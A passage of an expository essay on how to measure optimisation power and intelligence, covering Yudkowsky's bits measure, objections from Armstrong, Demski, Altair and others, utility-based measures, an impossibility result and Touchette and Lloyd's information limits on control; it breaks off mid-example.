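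The argument depends heavily on the premise that a suitable policy exists, which is mostly a claim about the environment. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* asked how the calculation changes when the domain makes some desirable outcomes impossible. Yudkowsky's formula still applies, since it scores only what the agent reaches. But his rule for prediction fails, because an observer who knows that an agent is brilliant, but not whether anything it could do would work, has no good reason to be confident that it will succeed.

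The remaining link, between intelligence and finding good policies, may hold simply because of what "intelligent" means, as with Legg and Hutter's definition. Explaining an agent's success by its optimisation power is empty if the success is the only evidence for that power.

When Hanson asked how optimisation power differed from wealth and power, Yudkowsky answered that he didn't equate intelligence with the number of bits an agent achieves in some arbitrary domain. He defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", where "efficient" and "cross-domain" each rule out some kinds of optimisation.

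"Cross-domain" excludes narrow skill. In Yudkowsky's example, bees build hives and beavers build dams, but people can build both. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. This part of the definition gives the argument some factual content, because success in one domain does not logically imply success in another. An observer can measure how an agent does in several domains and predict how it will do in another, and the prediction could be wrong.

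The word "efficient" excludes success achieved only by using vast resources. Natural selection has produced butterflies, which engineers can't make, but it has had 3.85 billion years and about 10⁴⁴ experiments, according to *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used. In *What is Intelligence?*, Muehlhauser (2013) adopted this ratio as a working definition, while granting that it was imprecise.

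The ratio of bits to computing operations doesn't work well. Yudkowsky compares a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratio is the same for both, though he suspects that the second is much better designed. Comparing each mind with random guessing strongly supports him. A 40-bit target takes about 2⁴⁰ guesses, or 1.1 trillion, so if each guess took one operation, the first mind would do about as well as guessing. An 80-bit target takes about 10²⁴ guesses, and the second mind hits it with about 600 billion times fewer operations than guessing would need.

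Hanson preferred the economists' production function, which gives output as a function of all the inputs and so shows how much each extra unit of an input adds. Yudkowsky objected that this needs a common scale for inputs and outputs, which markets provide for steel but not for memories or essays. He admitted that his own division was "handwaving", and said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources.

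This weaker version is enough to keep the argument from being trivial, because we can determine which of two agents is more intelligent on one set of problems, given equal resources, and then check whether that agent also gets more of what it wants in a war or a market.

### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky returned to the definition in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book argues that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. The book's online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, defines intelligence by the work it does, much as an engine is anything that turns other forms of energy into motion. Intelligence does two kinds of work, predicting what will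 happen and steering towards some outcomes rather than others. The stock market predicts share prices, and the chess program Stockfish steers games of chess.

We can score predictions without knowing what the predictor wants. Suppose a forecaster believes there is an 80% chance that the sky is blue and a 20% chance that it is grey. If the reward is the probability they gave to the colour they then see, honesty averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, while claiming to be certain of blue averages 0.8. (The supplement gives 0.64 for honesty, which leaves out the second term.) If the reward is instead the base-2 logarithm of that probability, honesty gives the highest average. It averages −0.72, compared with −0.76 for claiming a 70% chance of blue and −0.79 for claiming 90%. A forecaster who claims to be certain of blue scores minus infinity on the first grey day.

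Steering leaves the choice of goal open. Good forecasters tend to converge because there is only one world to forecast, but two equally skilled generals on opposite sides won't steer towards the same result. An observer therefore has to know what someone wants in order to judge how well they steer. If Alice hates pineapple on pizza and Bob loves it, ending up with a pineapple pizza counts against her competence and in favour of his.

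Optimisation power combines prediction and steering in a single score. A driver who ends up in the wrong place gets a low score whether he misjudged the roads or lost control of the car. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 account distinguishes between faulty beliefs, faulty action and an unusual aim. But the logarithmic rule applies only to prediction, and they offer no corresponding score for steering, which matters most for control over outcomes.

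Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book, repeats the charge of circularity. It argues that if intelligence includes steering by definition, every sufficiently intelligent system must shape the world, so the apparent hypothesis is a tautology. Yet an economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without clearing it.

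According to the supplement's reply, good prediction takes work, and some of that work is steering. Someone testing a theory in physics has to design an experiment, build the apparatus and change the plan if it needs stronger magnets. Even choosing what to think about next is a kind of steering. Reason counters that a weather model able to run experiments would be more accurate than one that couldn't, but would still have no control over the weather.

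The reviewer is right about the weather model. The supplement shows that a good predictor needs to control some things, such as its own reasoning and instruments, but not necessarily what it predicts. The accusation of tautology is less convincing, since Yudkowsky and Soares accept others using the word "intelligence" differently. If "intelligence" meant only prediction, whether better prediction brings better steering would still be an open question, and it would be easier to see that the answer needed evidence.

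### Bigger spaces, kings and gambles

Tim Tyler, a regular commenter on Yudkowsky's posts, objected that optimisation power depends largely on how many outcomes are possible. In one version of his example, an agent that prints a whole number wants it to be as small as possible, so it prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, there are 10¹⁰ possible numbers and the agent scores 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, it scores 66 bits for printing the same 0.

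The baseline distribution partly solves this problem, because extra outcomes don't change the score if they had no chance of happening. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* noted that without this rule, one could list endless ways of breaking the laws of physics and rank them all last, and anything that obeys those laws would then score as an extremely strong optimiser. But if the idle printer does produce random digits, the longer number makes 0 less likely by chance, so the score still doubles even though the agent's task is no harder.

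Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). Bits measure how hard it would be to find an equally good solution by chance, which may have little to do with how good the solution is. A reply in the discussion gives an example where solutions range in value from 0 to 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can't add more than 0.01. The reply attributes this to the problem rather than the measure, since some problems leave little room for improvement. That is a fair defence, but an agent can still have a large lead in bits and a negligible lead in anything it values.

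Later in 2012, Armstrong pointed out that an idiot king has more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant, and that a crude search program running across the whole internet has more than a far better one on an antique computer. He didn't consider this a flaw, because he thought the measure was meant to show how powerful a system is in its actual circumstances. But it is a serious limitation if we want to know what intelligence adds, because the king's higher score comes from his position. Comparing him with the peasant is informative only if they swap places or have the same means.

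The score also depends on what the agent wants. Armstrong imagines a system that wants to write a brilliant sonnet and an otherwise identical one that wants to write it in the Andromeda galaxy. The first may succeed and score highly, while the second will almost certainly fail. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the resulting scores differ by an enormous number of bits.

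Gambles cause a different problem. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores an action by averaging the optimisation power of its possible outcomes. In the room, an even chance of 20 or 22 degrees averages (3 + 1)/2 = 2 bits, the same as a guaranteed 21. Armstrong shows why no such average can be right in general. If the owner values exactly 20 degrees very highly and cares little about the other temperatures, the gamble is far better than a guaranteed 21. If they value 21 almost as much as 20 and detest 22, the gamble is far worse. The owner ranks the temperatures in the same order in both cases, so the average scores the two options equally each time.

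He also considered counting every gamble as an outcome. There would then be infinitely many outcomes, and a certain 20 degrees would be only one of them, so its share would be 0 and its optimisation power infinite. If a gamble's optimisation power were still the average over its possible results, an almost certain 16 degrees with a tiny chance of 20 would also score infinitely high, even though most gambles are better.

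Yudkowsky had already accepted in *Optimization* that gambles require a utility function. He proposed asking what fraction of the agent's possible plans have an expected utility at least as high as the chosen one. If only one plan in sixteen does, the choice scores 4 bits. This ranks gambles correctly, but it measures how well the agent chooses a plan, not how much control it has over the outcome. Even if every plan is hopeless, the agent gets the maximum score for choosing the best one. Other measures use utilities more directly, but they also have problems.

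### The effort of searching

Optimisation power does not depend on how the agent found its solution. A commenter on *Optimization* observed that if time, resources and the number of attempts don't matter, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which tries every option and keeps the best one.

Armstrong defended the measure against Tyler by arguing that limited resources do lower an agent's score. If an agent will be switched off in a year and its search is still unfinished by then, it achieves nothing. Tyler replied that the same search would then get different scores depending on whether it ran for ten minutes or ten years. Armstrong accepted this, because the score belongs to a whole system, including its program, hardware and power supply, and not to an algorithm in the abstract.

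Even with time limits, the measure can give an easy problem a higher score than a hard one. In a comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a reader called Toby compared two tasks that each require an output of ten million binary digits. In one, all the digits must be the same, so only two strings qualify and success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the other, the digits must form a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Many more strings qualify, so the score is lower, but writing the song takes much more intelligence.

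Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks trivial because people see at once that a short program solves it. He said it would be the harder of the two for a searcher that could only submit strings and be told "yes" or "no". He called what Toby had in mind "impressiveness", and thought it best to build that idea from the simpler one of optimisation. Another commenter answered that a searcher limited to "yes" or "no" is no longer solving the same problem.

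A commenter under *How to measure optimisation power* gave a cleaner example. One program subtracts numbers, and another finds values that make a complicated logical formula true, a problem with no known fast general method. It is easy to choose problems so that random guesses succeed equally often at both. The two programs then get the same score for success, even though a pocket calculator can do subtraction and the second program would be an extraordinary achievement.

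Yudkowsky left difficulty out because it depends on the searcher. Natural selection, for example, moves down a slope in small steps that a human engineer would skip by calculation. Random selection gives a common standard that favours neither. The score therefore measures how far an agent got but not how much thinking it took. A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* calls the first power, which outsiders can see in the results, and the second effort, which depends on the method of search.

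### What would have happened without the agent

In 2023 Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, questioned the baseline. The natural baseline, the observer's own beliefs about what will happen, already takes the agent's influence into account. For example, Yudkowsky is nearly sure that his friend will get him to the airport. If he gives that a probability of 0.99, then by his measure the friend's success counts as only about 0.01 bits of optimisation.

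A more sensible baseline has to leave out the friend's competence but keep the roads, the car and the traffic, and it isn't obvious how to do that. If the friend turns at random at each of the ten junctions, arrival by the only route counts as the 15.8 bits calculated earlier. If there is no friend, the car never moves and arrival counts as infinitely many bits. If the imaginary driver is aimless but follows road signs, arrival may count as 2 or 3 bits. Demski argues that someone has to decide what is part of the agent before they can remove it. We can then use the measure to confirm that something is an agent, but not to find agents in the first place.

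Experiments can sometimes supply the baseline. One commenter suggested measuring the tidying robot by setting up the same messy room twice and recording what happens with the robot and without it. Someone still has to decide what counts as the robot, which is easy enough for a machine on wheels. The method works much less well for a general or a government, because nobody can rerun the same war without them.

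A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* took the problem further, arguing that the better someone understands how an agent works, the less its success surprises them, so nothing would be an optimiser to an observer who knew everything. Alex Altair, who has worked on his own theory of optimisation, replied that this misreads the measure, which gives the surprise an observer would feel at the outcome if they believed that no optimiser was present. Someone who understands the robot perfectly can still say how unlikely a tidy room would have been without it.

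Altair adds that optimisation power measures optimisation but doesn't define it. He compares it to length, which measures how much of an object there is without defining what an object is. He says a system optimises when its state moves up an ordering. On that definition a process can optimise without any beliefs or plans, so calling it optimisation doesn't by itself imply intelligence.

Another participant found the comparison with length unconvincing because surprise, unlike the length of a table, depends on what someone believes. They thought choosing the right baseline was nearly the whole problem. Altair conceded that these worries were reasonable. He hoped to replace surprise with the length of the shortest description of the system's state, which doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, but he was still working on the mathematics.

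How much the choice of baseline matters depends on the comparison. If two agents share a ranking and each reaches one definite outcome, the agent with the better outcome never scores lower, whatever the baseline, because every outcome at least as good as the better one is also at least as good as the worse one. For example, a thermostat that reaches 20 degrees scores 1 bit more than one that reaches 21 when all temperatures are equally likely. Other baselines can change the size of that lead but can't reverse it. The ranking alone shows who did better in such cases. Bits are needed to compare agents that want different things or act in different places, and for those comparisons, changing the baseline can reverse the result.

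## Measures that use utilities, and an impossibility result

Armstrong showed that you can misjudge a gamble if you score it by its average optimisation power. These averages can even rank a set of options in exactly the wrong order.

A sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, also from 2023, gives an example with three outcomes that are equally likely by default. The agent values them at 0, 3 and 4, and it can either guarantee the 3 or take an even chance of 0 or 4.

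| Option | Expected utility | Average optimisation power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee the 3 | 3 | 0.58 |
| Do nothing | 2.33 | 0.72 |
| Even chance of 0 or 4 | 2 | 0.79 |

The agent prefers guaranteeing the 3 to doing nothing, and doing nothing to gambling. Average optimisation power reverses this order because averaging the bits treats them as utilities. The three outcomes score 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits, which places the middle one 37 per cent of the way from worst to best, whereas the agent places it at 75 per cent.

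### Early attempts to include utilities

Altair's *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012) had described the problem. Suppose two agents each reach an outcome that chance would match one time in eight, so both score 3 bits. If the outcomes the first agent missed were only slightly better than the one it reached, and the second agent missed far better ones, the first seems to have performed more impressively.

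He tried dividing the rate at which expected utility rises by expected utility itself. He wanted a steady amount of optimisation to produce exponential growth, as when an agent uses its gains to make further gains. But this division requires a natural zero, which utilities don't have.

Altair wondered whether there might be a natural zero after all, since an agent with no resources can't do anything. But that seems to be a zero for the agent's resources rather than its preferences, because someone with no heater still prefers some temperatures to others.

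A commenter suggested subtracting the average utility of all the agent's options from the expected utility of the chosen one, then dividing by the standard deviation of the options' utilities. The resulting score doesn't depend on the zero or unit used for utility. In the room with a dial, the eight settings have utilities from 0 to 7, so choosing 20 degrees scores (7 − 3.5)/2.29, or 1.53 standard deviations. Now add a ninth setting that burns the house down, with a utility of −1,000. The score for choosing 20 degrees falls to 0.36, and the score for choosing 16, the worst temperature, rises from −1.53 to 0.34. The best and worst temperatures now differ by only 0.02, even though the owner would never choose the added setting.

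*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries another measure. It subtracts the worst outcome's utility from every utility, then finds the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. The score is minus the base-2 logarithm of that share. In the three-outcome example, the best outcome supplies 4/7 of the total, so reaching it scores 0.81 bits. The best two outcomes supply all of it, so reaching the outcome worth 3 scores 0 bits. The gamble therefore still scores higher than the guaranteed 3, with 0.40 bits against 0.

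This score is also sensitive to outcomes that can't happen. Adding a fourth outcome worth −1,000 with probability 0 raises the scores for the 3 and the 4 to 0.58 and 1.58 bits, towards Yudkowsky's original figures. The scores rise because all the possible outcomes are now about equally far above the worst one, so a share of the utility is nearly the same as a share of the probability. According to the post, an imaginary disaster like this could push the scores as low as one liked. The calculation shows the opposite effect, but the objection still holds because an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score in either direction.

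### Utility as code length

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) starts instead from codes. An efficient code gives short descriptions to common things, as Morse code does by using a single dot for "e". If outcomes follow a distribution q, the best code uses −log₂ q(x) bits for outcome x. If the same code is used when outcomes follow another distribution, p, the average description length is the cross-entropy, −Σ p(x) · log₂ q(x).

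Wentworth deliberately picks a q that is wrong about the world as it stands and describes the world the agent wants. He turns the agent's utilities into probabilities, which in base 2 looks like this:

q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z = Σ 2^u(x)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives log₂ q(x) = u(x) − log₂ Z, so the average code length is

−Σ p(x) · log₂ q(x) = log₂ Z − Σ p(x) · u(x)

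The last sum is the expected utility, and the agent cannot change Z. Raising expected utility by one unit therefore shortens the average description of the world by one bit, so an agent that maximises expected utility also minimises the average description length.

Cross-entropy also equals the entropy of p plus the KL divergence D(p‖q). (Wentworth's post reverses the two distributions, as a reviewer later pointed out.) The agent can therefore shorten the description by making the world more predictable or by bringing it closer to the target distribution. In the heated room, with utilities from 0 to 7, the target distribution gives 20 degrees a probability of 0.502, 21 degrees half of that, and so on down to 0.004 for 16 degrees.

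| Room | Expected utility | Entropy | Divergence from target | Average code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heating or cooling | 3.5 | 3 | 1.49 | 4.49 |
| Thermostat at 20 | 7 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Thermostat jammed at 16 | 0 | 0 | 7.99 | 7.99 |
| Temperatures exactly as in the target | 6.03 | 1.96 | 0 | 1.96 |

This distinguishes the jammed thermostat from a good one, which entropy alone could not do, because the jammed device removes 3 bits of entropy but adds 6.5 bits of divergence. In the last row, a room that matches the model perfectly is worse for the owner than one that is always at 20, because the entropy term makes the single best outcome score better than a faithful copy of the target. Wentworth's description of a utility maximiser as trying to make the world look like a particular model should therefore not be read too literally.

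His description is accurate when the agent can't change the entropy. In Yudkowsky's example, the switch and the photon together have 1 bit of entropy before and after the agent acts. If having the switch at 1 is worth one unit and the photon doesn't matter, the divergence falls from 1.08 bits to 0.58, which accounts for the whole gain of half a unit. Wentworth shows that any problem can be set up this way by adding variables to the description of the world and making all their values equally likely under the target.

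These bits are hard to use as a measure of control because they depend on the scale of the owner's utilities. The thermostat saves 3.5 bits because it gains 3.5 units of utility. If the owner's utilities ran from 0 to 14, it would save 7 bits, and if they ran from 0 to 70, it would save 35. The target distribution would also become more sharply peaked, giving 20 degrees a probability of 0.75 in the first case and 0.999 in the second. But the owner would make the same choices on all three scales, so their behaviour couldn't show which number of bits is right. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes this objection, and it seems decisive. Wentworth himself points out that every utility function corresponds to a family of target distributions. His equivalence theorem describes what agents choose, but it doesn't supply a unit for measuring control.

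One commenter suggested that the unit might be set by how real agents choose, since they pick better options more often but don't always pick the best. The size of the utilities would then reflect how large a difference has to be before the agent bothers about it. This would make the scale observable, but the scale would depend on the agent's care or consistency. Two owners with identical rooms could have different scales because one was fussier about using the dial.

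A commenter on *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* objected to the idea that optimising means squeezing the world into a small set of states. If someone hates a randomly chosen quarter of a world's 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and likes the rest equally, reaching the states they like narrows the world from 100 bits to 99.58. That reduction is 0.42 bits whether the hated states are mildly annoying or unbearable. Wentworth's code length does depend on how bad they are. It falls by 0.25 bits if the gap in utility between liked and hated states is 1, and by 250 bits if the gap is 1,000. His result still holds, but his bits no longer count how many possibilities the agent has ruled out, which was what made bits an attractive unit.

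Another commenter asked about agents whose utility has no upper limit, such as one that always wants another paperclip. If each paperclip adds one unit of utility, Z is infinite and the target distribution doesn't exist. Wentworth's answer is to cap the number of paperclips, calculate the code lengths, and then raise the cap. As the cap rises, the code lengths grow without limit, but they all grow by the same amount, which cancels when outcomes are compared. Each extra paperclip still shortens the description by one bit. Like utility, the resulting scale has no natural zero, and only differences on it matter.

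### What six reasonable conditions leave open

The 2023 sequel approaches the problem from the other end, by stating what a good measure should do and working out which measures are left. The score may depend on the default distribution of outcomes, the distribution that the action produces, and the utility function. There are six formal conditions:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities make only small changes in the score.
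2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding the same number to every utility leaves the score unchanged.
4. An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores 0.
5. An action with higher expected utility has a higher score.
6. If an agent picks between two actions by tossing a coin, fair or biased, its score is the corresponding average of the scores for the two actions.

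The second and third conditions are there because utilities have no natural unit or zero. The sixth and last condition comes from information theory, where Shannon's entropy is an average of the information in individual outcomes. A measure that meets this condition is likewise an average of scores for individual outcomes.

Average optimisation power meets the second, third and sixth conditions and fails the rest. It fails the fourth and fifth because, in the table of three options, doing nothing scores 0.72 bits and the worst option scores highest. It fails the first because it can jump. If the owner of the heated room gradually comes to like 21 degrees as much as 20, the score for reaching 20 stays at 3 bits until the owner likes them equally, and then drops to 2.

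Proposition 1 of the sequel identifies every measure that meets all six conditions. Each of them has the form

score = (E₁ − E₀) / s

where E₁ is the expected utility with the action and E₀ is the expected utility by default. The divisor s is a positive number that can depend on the utilities and the default distribution but not on the action. It has to grow in proportion when someone multiplies all the utilities. One possible choice is the gap between the best and worst utilities, which gives the working thermostat a score of 3.5/7, or one half.

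The proof starts with the sixth condition, which makes the score an average of some number f(x) over the outcomes. The fifth condition makes these numbers rank every gamble as the utilities do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then implies that f can differ from the utility function only in its zero and unit. The fourth condition fixes the zero at the default expected utility, so only the unit is left to choose.

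The proposition has to exclude agents that are indifferent between all outcomes, because the conditions contradict one another when applied to them. This is a small restriction. By the second condition, shrinking an ordinary agent's utilities steadily towards zero never changes its score, so by the first condition its score should be the same when they reach zero. But every action then has the same expected utility, so the fourth condition requires a score of 0.

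A seventh, informal condition is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". "Not weird" excludes scores that depend on impossible disasters. "Interesting" means that the measure should give insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utilities directly, as Shannon's information did for probability. Measures of the form above are only expected utility in new units, and the sequel concludes that any measure that meets the first six conditions probably fails the seventh.

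The seventh condition probably fails, but Proposition 1 does not prove that it must. Nobody has defined "interesting", and a clever choice of s could conceivably be useful. Someone might also be content with the answer. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had already advised replacing bits with a measure that rises in proportion to utility, such as one that equals 0 at the default and 1 at the best possible outcome.

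Others doubt the conditions themselves. One reader imagined someone who wants as much income as possible and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and escape. If the job pays more, the fifth condition gives the job the higher score, although getting away with robbery is presumably harder. The reply was that the measure could reasonably credit only useful optimisation. That is a good reply if the question is whether agents get what they want. But the robber has shown that he can bring about an unlikely outcome. This is control in the third sense, the range of things an agent could do, and a score based on his utilities will miss it.

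### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents, proposed a measure that keeps the first five conditions and gives up the sixth. It starts with a measure of disturbance, meaning how far an action moves the probabilities of outcomes away from the default, whether for better or worse. An action's score is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as much expected utility:

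score = the minimum of D(p‖p′) over every p′ whose expected utility is at least E₁

Here p is the default distribution, and the KL divergence measures disturbance, though other measures could be used. When an action lowers expected utility, its score is the negative of the smallest disturbance that would restore expected utility to the default level.

In the three-outcome example, guaranteeing the 3 is an infinite disturbance, because it rules out two outcomes that were possible before. But most of that disturbance isn't needed to reach an expected utility of 3. Changing the probabilities of 0, 3 and 4 from one third each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 gives the same expected utility with a disturbance of only 0.14 bits, so guaranteeing the 3 scores 0.14 bits. The gamble on 0 or 4 scores −0.02 and doing nothing scores 0, so the scores rank the three options in the agent's order of preference. On this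 measure, making an outcome certain matters only through its effect on expected utility.

The behaviour near certainty is quite different from that of the other measures. Suppose an agent wants a fair coin to land heads, and values heads at 1 and tails at 0.

| Chance of heads | Gain in expected utility | Average optimisation power (bits) | Garrabrant's measure (bits) | Same, with the divergence reversed (bits) |
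|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.49 | 0.99 | 2.3 | 0.92 |
| 99.9% | 0.499 | 0.999 | 4.0 | 0.99 |

Each further nine in the probability of heads adds about 1.7 bits to Garrabrant's measure, with no upper limit, while the other measures have almost reached their ceilings. Which behaviour is better depends on the purpose. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent is worth very little to someone who tosses the coin once, but it raises the chance of a hundred heads in a row from 37 per cent to 90.

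The last column measures the divergence of the new distribution from the default, instead of the default's divergence from the new one. This direction caps the score at 1 bit, when it would otherwise have no upper limit, so anyone who adopts the measure has to defend the direction as well as the general idea.

The sixth condition fails when the agent tosses a second, fair coin to decide whether to push the first coin to a 90 per cent chance of heads or leave it alone. The chance of heads is then 70 per cent, which scores 0.13 bits, but the average of the two separate scores is 0.37 bits. A practical drawback is that the measure doesn't score single outcomes. Someone who sees the coin land heads once can't say how many bits the agent achieved without knowing the chances, whereas Yudkowsky's measure gives heads 1 bit.

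### Whether a ranking is enough

Altair had changed his mind about what a ranking leaves out by the time he wrote *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023). He says the ordering in his definition of optimisation is "emphatically not a utility function", because many optimising processes never have to choose between gambles. Natural selection produces mutations, some of which die out, without weighing one gamble against another. An algorithm that repeatedly adjusts numbers to reduce an error moves in whichever direction the error falls. Dovetail, a research group, uses similar terms and treats agents as a special kind of optimising process.

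Altair's examples are a space probe that rolls to the bottom of a crater and a rocket that carries samples back to Earth. For the rocket, nearly every state has one of two ranks, depending on whether the samples are safely home. Saying how many times better the higher rank is than the lower would add nothing.

Altair also removes one of the faults that the six conditions exposed. He calls Yudkowsky's measure "absolute optimisation", and defines relative optimisation as the difference in absolute optimisation between two states. In the heated room, going from 18 degrees to 21 is 2 − 0.68 = 1.32 bits. Staying at the same temperature is 0 bits, and moving down the ranking is negative. Successive steps add up, so going from 18 to 22 (0.32 bits) and then from 22 to 21 (1 bit) also totals 1.32 bits. For systems that drift up or down the ranking anyway, *Draft: The optimization toolbox* adds a tool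 he calls counterfactual optimisation.

All this works for a system that follows a single definite course, which is the setting Altair says he has been working in. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) raises a problem for cases where the outcome depends on chance. Suppose one agent has an even chance of the best outcome or the third best, and another has a 99 per cent chance of the second best and a 1 per cent chance of the fourth. As with Armstrong's gambles, we can't tell from a ranking of the outcomes which agent has done better.

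The same post describes a difficulty that arises even when nothing is left to chance. A system passes through many states, so someone has to choose which moment to score or how to combine the moments. Ranks can't be meaningfully averaged, and using the highest, lowest or median rank favours different agents. Scoring a room by its best moment favours a heater that reaches 20 degrees once and then breaks down, while scoring it by its worst moment favours one that never lets the room get very cold. One response is to count only the final state, since an agent that cares about the past will have memories or records that form part of that state, but someone still has to decide which moment is final.

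These problems can be avoided by using a reference distribution to turn ranks into numbers, but if the numbers are then added or averaged, the best optimiser is whichever agent has the highest expected total. The 2024 post cites this as a reason to doubt that ranking was ever a real alternative to utilities. The criticism is fair for any measure that averages bits, because averaging introduces utilities that nobody chose. It is weaker against Altair's definition of optimisation, which lets us say that the probe went downhill without assigning it a number.

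A ranking alone can also settle more comparisons between gambles than the dispute suggests. Suppose one thermostat reaches 20 degrees on nine evenings in ten and another on eight in ten, and both leave the room at 16 otherwise. Every utility function that fits the owner's preference for 20 degrees over 16 favours the first. The same holds whenever one agent is at least as likely as the other to reach each level of the ranking or better, and more likely to do so for at least one level. Utilities are necessary only when each agent is more likely than the other to reach some level or better, as with the two agents in the 2024 example.

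### Comparing two agents on one scale

When two agents have the same utilities and the same default, the choice of measure affects the size of the measured difference between them but not which agent ranks higher. Plain expected utility, Garrabrant's measure and every measure allowed by Proposition 1 rank them in the same order because they all meet the fifth condition. We can therefore test whether a more intelligent agent does better at a given task without first finding the correct unit of control.

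Comparisons between agents with different goals or defaults are much less secure. Suppose two neighbours' utilities both range from 0 to 7. The first has a poor room with a default expected utility of 3.5, which her heater raises to 5.25. The second has a comfortable room with a default of 6.3, which his heater raises to 6.93. She has more control if we measure the gain as a share of the distance from worst to best (25 per cent against his 9), but he has more if we measure it as a share of the improvement that was still possible (90 per cent against her 50). Both choices of s satisfy the six conditions, provided that the default isn't already perfect.

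Garrabrant's measure would give a single answer in bits, but that answer would still depend on the task. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two copies of an agent that differ only in their goals, one easy and the other impossible. The copy with the easy goal should score higher if the score measures achievement, but the two should score the same if it measures capability. No single number can do both, and the commenter concludes that utilities should be used to compare only agents with the same utility function. Testing each copy with both goals would show that they are equally capable, which a universal scale for outcomes could not.

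*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures a related quantity, how far a system is directed at a goal, with respect to either a known utility function or a whole class of possible ones. It does not measure how much more the system could achieve with greater intelligence. Measuring that would require knowing what the system can observe and what its actions can change, and a better scale for its utilities would not provide this information.

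## How much control a bit of information can buy

The tortoise's shell narrows the range of outcomes without observing anything, but the fencer has to watch. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd found that each bit of information an agent gathers lets it lower the entropy of its environment by at most one bit more than it could without that information. Their *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) gave a fuller account with a different proof.

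### The theorem

Let X be the state of the environment before the agent acts, A its action and Y the state afterwards. The rules of the environment, which give the probability of each final state for every starting state and action, stay fixed. The theorem is

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A)

The left-hand side is the entropy reduction the agent achieves. I(X;A) is the mutual information between the starting state and the action, which is 0 for a blind policy. B is the largest entropy reduction any blind policy could achieve from any starting distribution. It depends only on the rules of the environment and the available actions, so it is the same for every agent that shares them.

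In Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example, the environment has two states and the agent can either leave the state alone or switch it, as with a fair coin lying on a table. An agent that doesn't look can't make heads more likely, because turning a fair coin over leaves its state just as uncertain, so B is 0. An agent that looks gains 1 bit of information. By turning the coin over whenever it shows tails, it lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0, which is the largest reduction the theorem allows. If the agent could also pick the coin up and put it down heads up, B would be 1 bit and it wouldn't need to look.

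The room with the 4-degree heater also reaches the limit. Neither setting turns two different starting temperatures into the same final temperature, so B is 0. The best rule uses 1 bit of information and lowers the entropy from 3 bits to 2.

Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite of control, but not all of it. It is a prerequisite only for agents that start out uncertain about their environment, so the owner whose room is always at 16 degrees doesn't need it. The theorem also covers only a single step. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* compares the systems it studies to a communication channel without memory, and leaves controllers that remember, learn and adapt to later work.

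### The proof

The 2004 proof relies on treating a sighted policy as a collection of blind ones.

1. Sort the occasions by the action the agent takes. Whenever it takes action a, the starting states follow the distribution p(x|a), and the agent does the same thing every time. A blind policy that always took action a would get the same results from that distribution. The entropy within this group therefore can't fall by more than B, so H(X|a) − H(Y|a) ≤ B.
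2. Average over the actions, weighting each by how often the agent takes it. This gives H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B.
3. Knowing the action can't increase the average uncertainty about the result, so H(Y) is at least H(Y|A). It follows that H(X|A) − H(Y) ≤ B.
4. Add I(X;A), which equals H(X) − H(X|A), to both sides. The terms in H(X|A) cancel, leaving the theorem.

In the heated room, the evenings fall into two groups, heater on and heater off. Each group has 2 bits of entropy both before and after. The overall entropy falls only because both groups end up at the same four temperatures.

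With the 10-degree heater, the two groups would have no temperature in common, so anyone could tell from the final temperature whether the heater had been on, and the owner's 1 bit would be wasted. Touchette and Lloyd prove that when every action changes the entropy by the same amount, an agent gets the full benefit of its information only if the result is statistically independent of the action.

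Their original proof instead treats the system, the controller and their surroundings as one closed whole whose total entropy can't change, as in Yudkowsky's example of the switch and the photon.

### A guessing game

A computer randomly picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits and hides it. A player then types a string. If the two strings match, the result is 00000; otherwise, it is the computer's string. The player aims to make the result as predictable as possible.

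A blind player should type any string except 00000. If the player types 11111, the result is 00000 two times in 32, because it comes up whether the computer picked 00000 or 11111. The result is never 11111, and each of the other 30 strings comes up once in 32. The entropy is (2/32) × 4 + (30/32) × 5, or about 4.94 bits, down from 5 bits at the start.

Now suppose the player sees some of the computer's digits, copies them and types 1 for the rest.

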